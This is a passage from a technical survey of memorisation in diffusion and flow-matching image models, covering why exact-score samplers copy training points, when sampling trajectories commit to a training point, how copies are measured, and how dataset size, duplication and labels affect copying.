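Training points on the origin's side of the mean $\bar x$ appear slightly too often, because the sampler starts from a Gaussian centred at the origin while the noised data are centred at $\bar x$. Moving the centre of the starting Gaussian to $\bar x$ removes this error. The largest remaining error is of order $1/\sigma^4(T)$, and it makes training points appear too rarely if they lie far from the mean in the directions in which the data vary.

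When sampling starts from a Gaussian centred at the origin with $\sigma(T)=5$, the reverse SDE returns the training points $-2$, $0$ and $3$ about 34%, 34% and 32% of the time, and the ODE returns them about 34%, 36% and 30% of the time. The ODE is further from equal frequencies because the KL divergence of its distribution from that of the noised data stays constant during sampling, whereas the SDE's fresh noise reduces it. These errors shrink as $\sigma(T)$ grows. Every sample is still a copy of a training point, and the errors affect only how often each one appears.

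### The same theorem in flow matching

Shortly before Baptista and colleagues published their theorem, Gao and Li (2024) studied individual trajectories of the empirical velocity $v_N$ in *How Do Flow Matching Models Memorize and Generalize in Sample Data Subspaces?* These trajectories run from noise at $t=0$ to data at $t=1$. Gao and Li assert in Theorem 4.6 that the set of all endpoints equals the set of training points "up to a finite set", which allows for exceptions such as a trajectory that starts at the midpoint of two training points.

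Their method is to separate the term of $v_N$ that is linear in $x$ and solve for the rest. With $m_N$ for the weighted average of the training points, this gives

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+\int_0^t\frac{1-t}{(1-r)^2}\;m_N(x_r,r)\,dr .$$

The current sample is thus a scaled-down copy of the starting noise plus a weighted average of all earlier denoiser outputs. As $t\to1$, the noise term vanishes, and half of the weight in the integral falls on the period when the remaining time $1-r$ was less than twice its present value, $1-t$. The denoiser's output has no component in directions outside the span of the training images, so the noise in those directions shrinks exactly in proportion to $1-t$.

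If $m_N(x_t,t)$ converges, the sample converges to the same limit. But $m_N$ depends on the sample's own position, so its convergence needs a proof. Wan and colleagues point out that Gao and Li's proof implicitly assumes that $m_N$ converges, and they prove convergence for almost every starting point under weak conditions on the data.

Gao and Li also argue that the exceptional cases have zero probability because the starting noise is Gaussian. Having few exceptional endpoints is not enough to show this, since in the plane a whole line of starting points can lead to one midpoint. The argument can be completed using the distribution of the samples, which at time $t$ is the mixture of the Gaussians $\mathcal N(t\,x^{(n)},(1-t)^2I)$. This mixture tends to the empirical measure as $t\to1$. If almost every trajectory converges, the endpoints must follow the empirical measure, so the probability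 of ending anywhere other than a training point is zero.

The heat-flow result gives the same conclusion. The rescaled sample $x_t/t$ satisfies the equation in $s$ with noise level $s = (1-t)/t$, so almost every trajectory ends at a training point. Its distance from that point at time $t$ is at most a constant times $1-t$.

In flow matching, unlike in diffusion, the mixture at $t=0$ is exactly the standard Gaussian from which the sampler starts, whatever the training data. No mismatch between the two distributions therefore distorts how often each training point is generated. Ruthotto and Treister state that the exact flow generates the empirical measure itself, so each training point appears with probability $1/N$.

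## When during sampling is the training point chosen?

With the exact empirical score, almost every trajectory ends at a training point, but the convergence theorems do not establish when its endpoint becomes fixed. The sampler averages over many training images until then, and afterwards only restores one of them.

As before, dividing the sample by $m(t)$ puts every schedule on the same scale, with noise level $\rho=\sigma/m$, which is $(1-t)/t$ for flow matching. The sampler's path on this scale depends on how many training points have significant weight in the denoiser's average.

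### From the mean to a cluster to a point

Wan and colleagues divide a trajectory of the flow matching ODE into three stages. At first $\rho$ is large compared with the spread of the data, so all weights are close to $1/N$ and the sampler moves toward the mean of the dataset. They prove that while $\rho$ is above a threshold set by the starting distance and the diameter of the dataset, the distance to the mean falls at least as fast as $\rho^{1-\zeta}$. Here $\zeta$ can be any number between 0 and 1, and a smaller value gives a faster rate but a higher threshold.

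In the next stage, the sampler commits to a cluster of training points. Suppose a group of training points has diameter $D$ and every other training point is more than $2D$ from the group's convex hull. A sampler within $D/2$ of the hull is less than $1.5D$ from every point in the group and more than $1.5D$ from every point outside it. Once the noise is low enough, the outside points have almost no weight in the denoiser's output, which therefore lies close to the hull. The sampler cannot leave the neighbourhood and must end in the cluster. The same argument applies in the last stage, with the shrunken Voronoi cell of a single training point in place of the neighbourhood of the hull.

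Wan and colleagues ran the exact denoiser on 144 points in three discs in the plane, about 2.6 across in total. One trajectory started at $\rho=100$, at a distance of 122 from the mean, and headed for the mean at least until $\rho=13$. At about $\rho=0.65$ it was clearly turning towards the smallest cluster, which has 20 points. It was heading for a single point by the time $\rho$ was a few thousandths. The endpoint's nearest neighbour was only 0.06 away, so the denoiser kept averaging the two until the noise was very low. Another trajectory, which started near the data, overshot the mean before a cluster captured it.

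### The cells move during sampling

In the original coordinates, the partition starts out contracted around the origin and expands during sampling. The weights at time $t$ depend on the distances from $x$ to the shrunken points $m(t)x^{(n)}$, or $t\,x^{(n)}$ in flow matching, so the relevant cells are the Voronoi cells of the shrunken data. Since $|x-m\,x^{(n)}|=m\,|x/m-x^{(n)}|$, these are the final cells scaled by $m(t)$.

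A sample can therefore change cells without moving. For the training points $-2$, $0$ and $3$, the cell boundaries in flow matching are at $-t$ and $1.5t$. The position $x=0.9$ is in the cell of 3 at $t=0.5$, when the upper boundary is 0.75, and in the cell of 0 at $t=0.8$, when the upper boundary is 1.2. At $t=0.1$, the cell of 0 runs from $-0.1$ to $0.15$ and contains about 11% of the samples, although a third of all samples will end at 0.

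Near a boundary no single point dominates. Gao and Li bound how often a sample lies in such a region. If all training points are at least $M$ apart, the probability that the largest weight is at most $\tau$ satisfies

$$\mathbb P\big(\max_n w_n\le\tau\big)\le\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{1-t}{t}\,\frac{N(N-1)}{M}\,\log\frac{\tau(N-1)}{1-\tau}.$$

The undecided region thus shrinks at least as fast as $\rho$. The factor $N(N-1)$ comes from adding up the boundaries between all pairs of points, and it makes the bound useless for real datasets. With 50,000 images and $\tau=0.99$, the right-hand side falls below one only when $\rho$ is less than about $10^{-10}M$.

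### Duplicates and isolated points

If a training point occurs $k$ times, its weight is multiplied by $k$. The surface on which it ties with a neighbour at distance $L$ then moves towards the neighbour by

$$\frac{\rho^2\log k}{L}.$$

Suppose the training points are $-1$ and $+1$, with ten copies of $+1$. The position where $-1$ and $+1$ get equal weight moves from 0 to about $-0.29$ at $\rho=0.5$. At $\rho=1$ it moves to $-1.15$, so even a sampler exactly at $-1$ gives more weight to $+1$. The shift vanishes as $\rho\to0$, leaving the ordinary cells, but by then ten elevenths of the trajectories are heading to $+1$.

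Wan and colleagues give a noise level below which no trajectory can leave the shrunken cell of $x^{(n)}$. Let $a_n$ be the fraction of the dataset that consists of copies of this point, $\text{sep}_n$ its distance to the nearest other point, $\text{diam}$ the diameter of the dataset and $\delta$ the margin of the shrunken cell. When $C_n>1$, the level is

$$\rho_n=\frac{\delta}{2\sqrt{\log C_n}},\qquad C_n=\frac{2\,\text{sep}_n}{\text{sep}_n^2-\delta^2}\sqrt{\frac{1-a_n}{a_n}}\ \text{diam}.$$

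Duplicating a training point increases $a_n$ and so raises $\rho_n$, which agrees with the finding that trained models copy duplicated images more often. Isolation has a stronger effect. An isolated point allows a larger margin $\delta$, and if $\delta$ is a fixed fraction of the separation $\text{sep}_n$, $\rho_n$ grows roughly in proportion to $\text{sep}_n$.

For CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled to $[-1, 1]$ and $\delta=1$, the average $\rho_n$ is about 0.17. A common 18-step sampler reaches this level in the last quarter of its steps. By the formula, a hundred copies of an image would raise its $\rho_n$ only to about 0.20. These figures are worst-case guarantees, so the training image may be determined much earlier on a typical trajectory.

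### Speciation

*Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) uses methods from statistical physics to calculate when typical trajectories commit to a training point. It assumes the exact empirical score and lets the dimension $d$ and the number of training points $N$ both go to infinity. Its arguments are rigorous by the standards of theoretical physics but are not complete proofs. The forward process has $m(t)=e^{-t}$ and $\sigma^2(t)=1-e^{-2t}$, so sampling runs from large $t$ down to 0.

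Suppose the data fall into two classes, such as photographs of pandas and of seashores. The difference between the classes appears as one large eigenvalue $\Lambda$ of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction that separates them. Noising shrinks this variance to $\Lambda e^{-2t}$ and adds noise of variance close to 1. The classes therefore become distinguishable at the speciation time $t_S$, when

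$$\Lambda e^{-2t_S}=1,\qquad t_S=\tfrac12\log\Lambda .$$

At speciation, the rescaled noise level $\rho$ has fallen to about $\sqrt\Lambda$, the standard deviation of the data in that direction. A trajectory can still end in either class until speciation, when its class becomes fixed. Because $\Lambda$ typically grows in proportion to $d$, the speciation time grows like $\frac12\log d$.

In the earlier example with training points at $\pm1$, the sampling ODE near the midpoint is approximately $dx/dt=x(1-1/t^2)/t$. The factor $1-1/t^2$ changes sign at $t=1$, where the noise level equals the standard deviation of the data. The sampler moves towards the midpoint at higher noise and away from it, to one side or the other, at lower noise. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes speciation in one dimension as a pitchfork bifurcation, in which one stable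 position splits into two. With only two training points, choosing a class also means choosing a point, but in a large dataset these are separate events.

### Collapse and the random energy model

At the collapse time $t_C$, the training point that a typical trajectory will reach becomes fixed. We can find $t_C$ by adding noise to a training image $x^{(1)}$ to get $x=x^{(1)}+\rho\eta$, then comparing the weight that the empirical denoiser at $x$ gives to $x^{(1)}$ with the total weight it gives to all the other images.

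For Gaussian data with variance $\gamma^2$ in each coordinate, a short calculation gives the answer. The unnormalised weight of $x^{(1)}$ is $e^{-|\eta|^2/2}$, and in high dimension $|\eta|^2$ is close to $d$, so this is about $e^{-d/2}$. The average weight of an independent image is

$$\Big(\frac{\rho^2}{\rho^2+\gamma^2}\Big)^{d/2}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{|x|^2}{2(\rho^2+\gamma^2)}\Big)\approx\Big(1+\frac{\gamma^2}{\rho^2}\Big)^{-d/2}e^{-d/2},$$

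because $|x|^2$ is close to $d(\rho^2+\gamma^2)$. The other images together therefore have about $N(1+\gamma^2/\rho^2)^{-d/2}$ times the weight of $x^{(1)}$. Setting this ratio to one gives the collapse level

$$\rho_C=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{N^{2/d}-1}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad t_C=\tfrac12\log\Big(1+\frac{\gamma^2}{N^{2/d}-1}\Big).$$

The second form is the formula of Biroli and colleagues, who also use standard methods from physics to check whether the average of exponentials is reliable. Such an average can mislead, because a few extremely rare close neighbours may supply most of it. The same difficulty arises in the random energy model, a simple model of glass with exponentially many states whose energies are independent random numbers. At high temperature a huge number of states share the probability, but below a critical temperature the system condenses into a few states of lowest energy.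 Here the training images are the states, their squared distances from $x$ set the energies, and $\rho^2$ acts as the temperature. The calculation for this model puts the condensation exactly at $t_C$, so the simple average gives the right answer down to that point.

There is also a geometric reading. Noised copies of one training image lie close to a sphere of radius $\rho\sqrt d$ around it. At high noise the $N$ balls overlap and cover the region occupied by the noised population. Collapse happens when their total volume becomes too small to cover it. For data that aren't Gaussian, Biroli and colleagues measure the volume of that region by its entropy. If $h(t)$ is the entropy per coordinate of the noised population, the condition becomes

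$$\frac{\log N}{d}+\tfrac12\log\big(2\pi e\,\sigma^2(t_C)\big)=h(t_C).$$

According to the Gaussian formula, delaying collapse until the noise level falls to $\rho$ takes $N=(1+\gamma^2/\rho^2)^{d/2}$ training points, a number that grows exponentially with the dimension $d$. The table gives noise levels in units of $\gamma$. The formula is exact only in the limit of high dimension, so the first row is a rough guide.

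| Dimension $d$ | Collapse level, 50,000 images | Collapse level, 5 million images | Images needed for a collapse level of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.22 | $10^{10}$ |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.75 | $10^{30}$ |
| 100 | 2.03 | 1.66 | $10^{100}$ |
| 3072 | 11.9 | 10.0 | $10^{3079}$ |

With 3072 independent coordinates, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, collapse happens near the start of sampling, and using a hundred times as many training images barely delays it. The transition is also sharp. With 50,000 training images, the other images together have about 6.6 times the weight of the original when the noise is 10% above the collapse level, and 8% of its weight when the noise is 10% below that level.

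Even an exponentially large dataset only delays collapse until closer to the end of sampling, and a sampler that continues to zero noise still copies a training point.

The transitions depend only on the distribution of the noised data, so the criteria apply to both deterministic and random samplers. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same regimes and criteria in models whose data are symbols instead of real numbers.

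### Commitment in trained networks

A trained network only approximates the empirical score, and the size of its error matters less than whether the error vanishes at low noise. Wan and colleagues added a fixed random vector to the exact CIFAR-10 denoiser, with a strength of $10\rho$ in each coordinate. The denoiser's outputs were almost unrecognisable until the last four steps, but the samples still ended at an average distance of about 1 from a training image, compared with about 0.1 without the perturbation and an average image norm of 27. An error of this kind can change which image the sampler copies but doesn't prevent copying.

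Trained networks also move samples towards the mean early in sampling. Wan and colleagues compared the exact denoiser with a pretrained one over 10,000 random starts on CIFAR-10. In the first four steps, down to a noise level of about 30, replacing either denoiser's output with the dataset mean would have changed the direction of movement by only about 1%. The evidence for movement towards clusters is weaker. When they started a pretrained model of human faces near dark or bright training images, it produced dark or bright faces accordingly.

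Biroli and colleagues tested their two transition times on U-Nets, a standard type of image network. They ran a trajectory to time $t$, copied it, and continued the two copies with independent noise. If both copies usually end in the same class, the class was already fixed at $t$. Across five image datasets with two classes each, the predicted speciation time $t_S$ ranged from 0.56 to 2.05. After rescaling time by $t_S$, the five curves of class agreement against time looked very similar, each rising from 50% well before speciation to 100% well after it.

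They measured collapse by finding when both copies would end at the same training image and, separately, when the nearest training image last changed. The two estimates agreed with each other and with the entropy condition. The tests used small datasets (2,000 images from ImageNet, or 200 from LSUN, a collection of scenes) because with more images the network could not represent the steep empirical score at low noise. When trained on 40,000 LSUN images, the same architecture generated new pictures. The tests therefore support the collapse criterion in networks that memorise, but the criterion gives no collapse time for a network that does not approximate the empirical score.

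Biroli and colleagues also point out that regularisation can do harm before speciation, when a score that is too smooth may yield realistic images but the wrong proportions of each class. After speciation, regularisation helps by preventing collapse.

*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues, 2026) tests commitment more directly. It defines a memorisation basin as the set of states from which no sequence of small pushes, each of length at most $\delta$, can lead to a new image. A trajectory inside a basin can't leave it under such pushes, because if it could, further pushes could then take it to a new image. The definition extends the idea of an absorbing cell to learned scores, where no Voronoi diagram is available.

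Checking every sequence of pushes is impossible, so Jaziri and colleagues looked for a sign that is easier to compute. They trained a U-Net on 4,096 celebrity photographs and tracked the Jacobian of its output, the matrix describing how the predicted noise responds to small changes in the input. At intermediate noise levels, one direction of response came to dominate, most strongly in trajectories that ended in copies. After this transition, the copying trajectories became much less sensitive to perturbations, and even pushes chosen to divert them gradually lost their effect. The transition locates the commitment only approximately, because trajectories that end in novel images go through a weaker version of it.

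### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are strongly correlated, so researchers often model images as points near a surface of much lower dimension than pixel space. George, Veiga and Macris (2025), in *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data*, repeated the collapse calculation for data on a flat $p$-dimensional surface in $d$ dimensions. The term $N^{2/d}$ becomes $N^{2/p}$, so the number of training images needed to delay collapse grows exponentially with $p$ rather than with the number of pixels. If CIFAR-10 lay on a flat surface of dimension 30, the $d=30$ row of the table would apply, and the collapse level would fall from 11.9 to about 1. For surfaces bent by a nonlinear function, George and colleagues obtain $t_C$ from an equation that has to be solved numerically. All of these results are for the exact score.

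On such a surface, a model could also lose the ability to vary in some directions before others. Achilli, Ventura and colleagues (2024), in *Losing dimensions*, call this geometric memorisation. They measure it by moving a point slightly in each direction and recording how the score changes. At low noise, the score pulls the point back strongly if the move takes it off the surface, and only weakly if it stays on. The number of directions with a weak pull therefore estimates the surface's dimension. This number is zero at an isolated training point, because the pull is strong in every direction.

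Their test case has 30 dimensions, with data in only seven of them. Two of the seven directions have variance 1 and five have variance 0.3. As the noise falls, the exact empirical score first reveals the two wide directions and then all seven. At still lower noise it reveals only five, because the wide directions have frozen while the narrow ones remain free. A network trained on 500 points showed the same sequence.

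The directions with the most variation freeze first. Moving the sample along a direction changes the weights of the training points more when the points differ more in that direction. In a wide direction they differ a lot, so a small move is enough to concentrate the weight on a few of them. In the theory of Achilli and colleagues, the noise level at which condensation occurs therefore depends on position and is higher along the wide directions. The theory includes some heuristic steps, such as a cap on the number of active training points to account for finite datasets.

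They also trained networks on subsets of five image datasets and estimated the dimension at one very low noise level. The estimate was stable with around 10,000 images or more, fell smoothly as the subset shrank from 10,000 to 1,000, and was close to zero below that. This fits a gradual loss of dimensions, but it is weaker evidence than the 30-dimensional case because they measured around a single position in image space, and a finite network could make a sharp transition look gradual.

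### Copied and new samples from the same model

The collapse time describes a typical point, although the density of training data varies from place to place. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, derive a condition for each location. They treat the model as a kernel density estimate with a fixed bandwidth and replace the Gaussian bumps with solid balls of radius $h$. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the probability that a random data point falls within $h$ of $x$. The estimated density at $x$ is zero if none of the $N$ training points does, which happens with probability

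$$\big(1-p_{\text{in}}(x)\big)^N\approx e^{-Np_{\text{in}}(x)} .$$

The outcome therefore depends on the expected number of neighbours, $Np_{\text{in}}$. With 50,000 training images, a location with $p_{\text{in}}=10^{-3}$ has about 50 neighbours, and the density estimate there is a local average. A location with $p_{\text{in}}=10^{-6}$ has 0.05 neighbours on average, and the estimate there is zero with probability 95%. Any probability that the model assigns to such a region is concentrated on isolated training points.

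In high dimension both quantities are exponential in $d$. Writing $N=e^{\alpha d}$ and $p_{\text{in}}(x)\approx e^{\nu_{\text{in}}(x)d}$, Merger and Goldt prove that the transition becomes sharp as $d\to\infty$, with memorisation where

$$\nu_{\text{in}}(x)<-\alpha .$$

A single model with a fixed bandwidth $h$ can therefore interpolate in dense regions and copy in sparse ones. A sampler that follows the exact score to zero noise shrinks $h$ to zero and copies everywhere, so the criterion applies only to a model that stops short of the exact solution and so keeps a nonzero effective bandwidth.

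Merger and Goldt trained U-Nets on subsets of CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and measured the sparsity around each training image by the mean squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. The models copied images in sparse regions more often, and as the training set grew, copying disappeared first in the dense regions. They copied trucks and cars more often than aeroplanes and ships, which vary less and have blue backgrounds. They also copied portraits with hats more often.

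These experiments support the direction of the effect but don't test the threshold, because nobody can measure $\nu_{\text{in}}$ directly from a dataset. The observed change with sparsity was also gradual, whereas the theory predicts a jump. Part of the trend may come from the rule for counting copies, which compares a sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest training images. An isolated image is far from all other training images, so a slightly blurred copy of it meets the rule more easily than an equally blurred copy of an image in a dense region. Merger and Goldt found almost no trend for held-out test images, but those images are not near-copies, so this result doesn't settle whether the rule contributes to the trend.

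## How often do trained models copy their data, and what makes it more likely?

A sampler that follows the exact empirical score copies a training image almost every time. Some trained networks also copy nearly always, while others produce no copies in thousands of samples. This variation comes partly from the training data and the prompts, and partly from how researchers define a copy.

### What counts as a copy

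In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) define memorisation for copyright disputes. They say a model has memorised a piece of training data if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece can be reconstructed from the model. They call generating such a copy "regurgitation", whatever the user intended, and a user's deliberate attempt to obtain one "extraction". Most measurements on image generators count copies among generated images, so they measure regurgitation. These counts are a lower limit on what a model has memorised, because it may also have memorised images that did not appear in the samples.

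The simplest measure of copying is the difference between two images' pixel values. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) used the root-mean-square difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted anything up to 0.15 as a copy. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. The measure can mistake plain pictures for copies. On CIFAR-10, even a threshold of 0.05 returned almost nothing but blue skies and green landscapes, which resemble one another without being copies. The measure can also miss a copy that is slightly shifted or cropped.

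Nasr and colleagues therefore switched to a relative distance for CIFAR-10, dividing a generated image's distance to its nearest training image by half its average distance to the 50 nearest. Unlike the one-third rule of Gu and colleagues, this measure still works if the copied image has one duplicate in the training set, but it fails if the image has 50.

A third approach compares images in a learned feature space, usually that of SSCD (self-supervised copy detection), a network trained to recognise edited versions of the same picture. SSCD turns each image into a vector, and the similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. This measure tolerates cropping and colour changes, but it has no natural cut-off for deciding what counts as a copy. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, examined images with a similarity above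 0.5, while *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) requires 0.7.

SSCD can also miss partial copies, because it describes the whole image with one vector. Somepalli and colleagues give the example of a generated image that copies a car from one training image and a tree from another. By the triangle inequality, the generated image can be close to both in feature space only if the two training images are close to each other, but they have nothing in common. Somepalli and colleagues therefore also tried splitting the vector into chunks and keeping only the best match between corresponding chunks. This can find copied objects, but it also returns looser matches that share a subject but few pixels.

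None of these measures exactly matches Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition. Whole-image distances test for a near-exact copy but not for a substantial portion, and matching by chunks can find a portion that isn't a near-exact copy. The definition contains no numbers, so it doesn't determine where to set a threshold.

A threshold also needs a baseline, because a model could produce something close to a training image by chance. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, obtain one from held-out images, which were not used in training. They measure how much more closely the samples resemble the training images than they resemble an equal number of held-out images. They then shuffle the labels "training" and "held-out" many times and recompute the measure each time. If the model has not memorised anything and the held-out images come from the same pool as the training images, the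 value for the true labels should be typical of the values for the shuffled labels.

An artificial example shows why the baseline matters. The data are standard Gaussian in ten dimensions, and the model draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.7 without seeing the training points. An older test for data copying gives a score of $-9.8$, which its users would read as overwhelming evidence of copying. The shuffling test gives a p-value of 0.91, which is no evidence of copying. The older test's score is so low because the model's samples lie near the centre, where they are closer to all real points, whether or not those points are in the training set.

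Even with a correct baseline, a positive result can mean overfitting without memorisation. Majhi and Bagchi tested 24 generators that copied practically nothing. For seven of them, significantly too many samples had a training image as their nearest real image. A count restricted to distances at which only near-duplicates occur was significant for none of the 24, and it still detected all four generators that did copy.

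### The first studies of large image generators

Somepalli and colleagues first tested small models trained on celebrity portraits. The model trained on 300 portraits mostly produced copies, and the one trained on 3,000 occasionally did. For the model trained on the full set of 30,000, the generated portraits were about as similar to the training portraits as the training portraits were to each other. Somepalli and colleagues also generated 1,000 images for each of 100 classes with a model trained on ImageNet, and found no copies.

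They then gave Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open text-to-image model, captions from 9,000 randomly chosen training images. About 170 of the generated images, or 1.88%, had a similarity above 0.5 to some training image. Many of these were partial copies, such as a familiar background behind a new subject. The phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced one particular sofa about 20% of the time. The true rate of copying was probably higher than 1.88%, because they searched only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data.

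Nasr and colleagues looked for copies of whole training images in 175 million pictures they generated with Stable Diffusion, using the captions of its 350,000 most duplicated training images. They found 94 training images by pixel distance and 109 after human inspection. For Imagen, a larger model from Google, they found 23 among the 1,000 most duplicated images. They also drew about a million samples from 16 models, each trained on half of CIFAR-10, and recovered 1,280 different training images.

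The two results for Stable Diffusion count different things, so they don't contradict each other. The 1.88% is the share of generated images that copy training images, including partial copies. The 109 are distinct training images that the model reproduced almost completely. They equal about 0.03% of the number of captions tried, even though those captions belonged to the images most likely to be copied.

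### Measurements from 2024 to 2026

Much of the recent work on images still uses versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion, both from 2022, whose training data is public. Researchers need that data to check for copies. Majhi and Bagchi tested 61 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was already known to copy, comparing each with control images that the model had not memorised. With the expected share of false discoveries limited to 5%, the test confirmed 36 of the 61. A version that scores each image by its most similar generation, and so detects occasional copying, confirmed 46. Because the images were already known to be copied, we can infer little from these rates about how often ordinary prompts produce copies.

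According to *You Don't Need All That Attention*, exact copies are much rarer in newer models whose developers removed duplicates from the training data. The remaining copying in Stable Diffusion 2 is mostly template copying, in which part of the picture is fixed and the rest varies. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* that about 85% of the known memorised prompts for this model begin with "Shaw Floors", the name of a flooring brand. These studies give no rate for the newest commercial image generators, whose training data are private.

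*Frame by Familiar Frame* (Rahman, Perera and Patel, 2024) found copied foregrounds and backgrounds in the output of several video models, and suggested that video models may be more prone to copying than image models because their datasets are smaller. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured copying of content and motion separately. For content, it used the highest SSCD similarity between any generated frame and any training frame. For motion, it compared optical flow, the map of how each pixel moves from one frame to the next, over three consecutive frame pairs.

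The motion measure works only if it ignores static scenes and camera pans, which look alike in unrelated videos. Excluding these raised its agreement with human judges from 0.63 to 0.87 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues used 500 captions chosen as likely to trigger copying, and recovered training videos from every open text-to-video model they tested. Some models also reproduced still images from the data used to train their image-generating components. Several had been trained further on private videos and still copied the earlier public ones, so they may also copy the private videos in ways outsiders cannot detect.

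### Small training sets

Training set size has the clearest effect on copying. Majhi and Bagchi trained small networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and drew 500 samples from each network.

| Training images | Training steps | Copies among 500 samples | Different images copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 483 | 96 |
| 200 | 100,000 | 401 | 128 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 103 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 2 | 2 |
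| 1,000 | 300,000 | 24 | 21 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is weaker evidence than it seems, because Majhi and Bagchi compared the samples with only 2,000 of the 50,000 training images. Gu and colleagues found no copies among 10,000 samples, which is stronger evidence because they searched the whole training set, but their rule misses copies of the many duplicated images in CIFAR-10. This may partly explain why Nasr and colleagues found copies among samples from CIFAR-10 models. They also drew a hundred times as many samples, from models trained on half as much data.

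To compare models by a single number, Gu and colleagues define effective model memorisation. It is the largest training set at which a given network and training procedure still behave almost like the exact solution:

$$\mathrm{EMM}_\zeta=\max\big\{N:\ \mathbb E[R_{\text{mem}}]\ge 1-\zeta\big\}.$$

Here $R_{\text{mem}}$ is the share of samples that are copies, averaged over training sets of size $N$. The definition assumes that adding data never increases copying. Gu and colleagues set $\zeta=0.1$, train on sets of increasing size, and interpolate to find the size at which the share falls below 90%. For their standard network on CIFAR-10, that size is about 1,000 images. At 2,000 images, 61% of the same network's samples were still copies.

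When trained on 1,000 images, Majhi and Bagchi's network produced copies in about 1% of its samples, whereas networks in Gu and colleagues' experiments did so in over 90%. The two studies count copies differently, but probably not differently enough to explain this gap. Majhi and Bagchi's network has 3.9 million parameters, while Gu and colleagues' starting model has about 56 million. Gu and colleagues also trained for ten times the usual number of epochs (passes through the data). No single dataset size is therefore safe for every model.

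Trained networks can memorise larger training sets at lower resolution. Their effective model memorisation rises from about 1,000 images at 32 by 32 pixels to just over 4,000 at 16 by 16 and about 8,000 at 8 by 8. The exact score would suggest the opposite, because it makes the sampler commit to a training image earlier when there are more dimensions. Multiplying each number of images by the number of values per image gives roughly 3.1, 3.1 and 1.5 million. We would expect this if the limit were the amount of detail the network can fit, although three data points can't establish that.

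The variety of the data mattered less. Using ten image classes instead of one, or mixing more varied dog pictures into a set of dogs, reduced copying only slightly.

### Duplicates

More sampling trajectories end at duplicated images because these images have more weight in the empirical score. Somepalli and colleagues found that a typical random image in Stable Diffusion's training data occurred 11.6 times, while training images that closely matched a generated picture (similarity above 0.5) occurred 34.1 times on average. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues recovered from the same model had at least 100 near-duplicates, partly because they searched among duplicated images.

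The effect of duplicating an image depends on how often it occurs relative to the others. Somepalli and colleagues point out that repeating every image 1,000 times would give the same model, provided the number of training updates stayed the same. Nasr and colleagues give the size of Stable Diffusion's training set as 160 million images. A hundred copies of one image would be less than one in a million of these, but the network would still train on that image a hundred times as often as on one that appears only once.

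With the exact empirical score, duplicating a training image only changes how often it is generated, but in a trained network it can also determine whether the image is copied at all. Copying doesn't require duplication, however. The small training sets above produce copies without it, and Nasr and colleagues recovered three unique images from Imagen after trying the 500 least like the rest of the data. The same search on Stable Diffusion, using 10,000 unusual images, found none.

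### Labels and captions

Most image generators are conditional, which means that the network receives a label or caption $c$ along with the noisy image. The training loss then contains only the pairs of image and condition that occur in the data. Minimising it separately for each condition gives the empirical denoiser as before, but with the average restricted to the images that carry that condition:

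$$D^N(x,t,c)=\frac{\sum_{n:\,c^{(n)}=c}e^{-|x-m(t)x^{(n)}|^2/2\sigma^2(t)}\,x^{(n)}}{\sum_{n:\,c^{(n)}=c}e^{-|x-m(t)x^{(n)}|^2/2\sigma^2(t)}} .$$

If $c$ does not occur in the data, both sums are empty and the formula is undefined. The network's output for $c$ does not affect the loss. If $c$ occurs once, with image $x^{(j)}$, that image has weight 1 at every noise level and position, so the denoiser always returns $x^{(j)}$. From any starting noise, the sampler moves to $x^{(j)}$ in a straight line in the rescaled coordinates, so a unique prompt determines the generated image.

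Suppose the training points $-2$, $0$ and $3$ from the earlier example have labels A, B and B. At $x=1$ and $\sigma=5$, the unconditional denoiser returns 0.40. The denoiser conditioned on label B averages the points at 0 and 3 and returns 1.46, while conditioning on label A returns exactly $-2$, even at this high noise level.

Baptista and colleagues show that the exact solution also returns training samples in the conditional case. If every caption in a dataset of captioned images is different, the exact solution copies the matching image for each training caption and is undefined for any new caption. A useful text-to-image model must therefore apply what it learns from one caption to others. Stable Diffusion does this to a large extent, since none of the copies that Somepalli and colleagues found reproduced the image its caption came from.

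Gu and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 with class labels copied more than unconditional ones. Copying stayed at about the same level when they replaced the true labels with random ones, which contain no information about the images. This ruled out their initial explanation, that the information in the labels caused the extra copying. Random labels still divide the training set into smaller groups, as the theory describes.

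Increasing the number of random labels confirmed this. With 5,000 training images that all shared one label, about 10% of samples were copies. With 1,000 labels, or five images per label on average, more than 90% were. When each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images had its own label, the share of copies exceeded 65% after about three times the usual training. The unconditional model produced no copies at any point in training. The exact solution would have reached 100% with unique labels, so the network still shared some information between labels.

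They found the same pattern when they trained Stable Diffusion further on photographs from ten classes. With 400 images, 22% of the output was copied when every image had the prompt "a picture", and 47% when the prompt named the class. With 2,000 images, these shares fell to 0.06% and 0.21%. Pretraining on a huge dataset therefore did not protect the model from copying a small one used in later training.

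### Too few directions of variation

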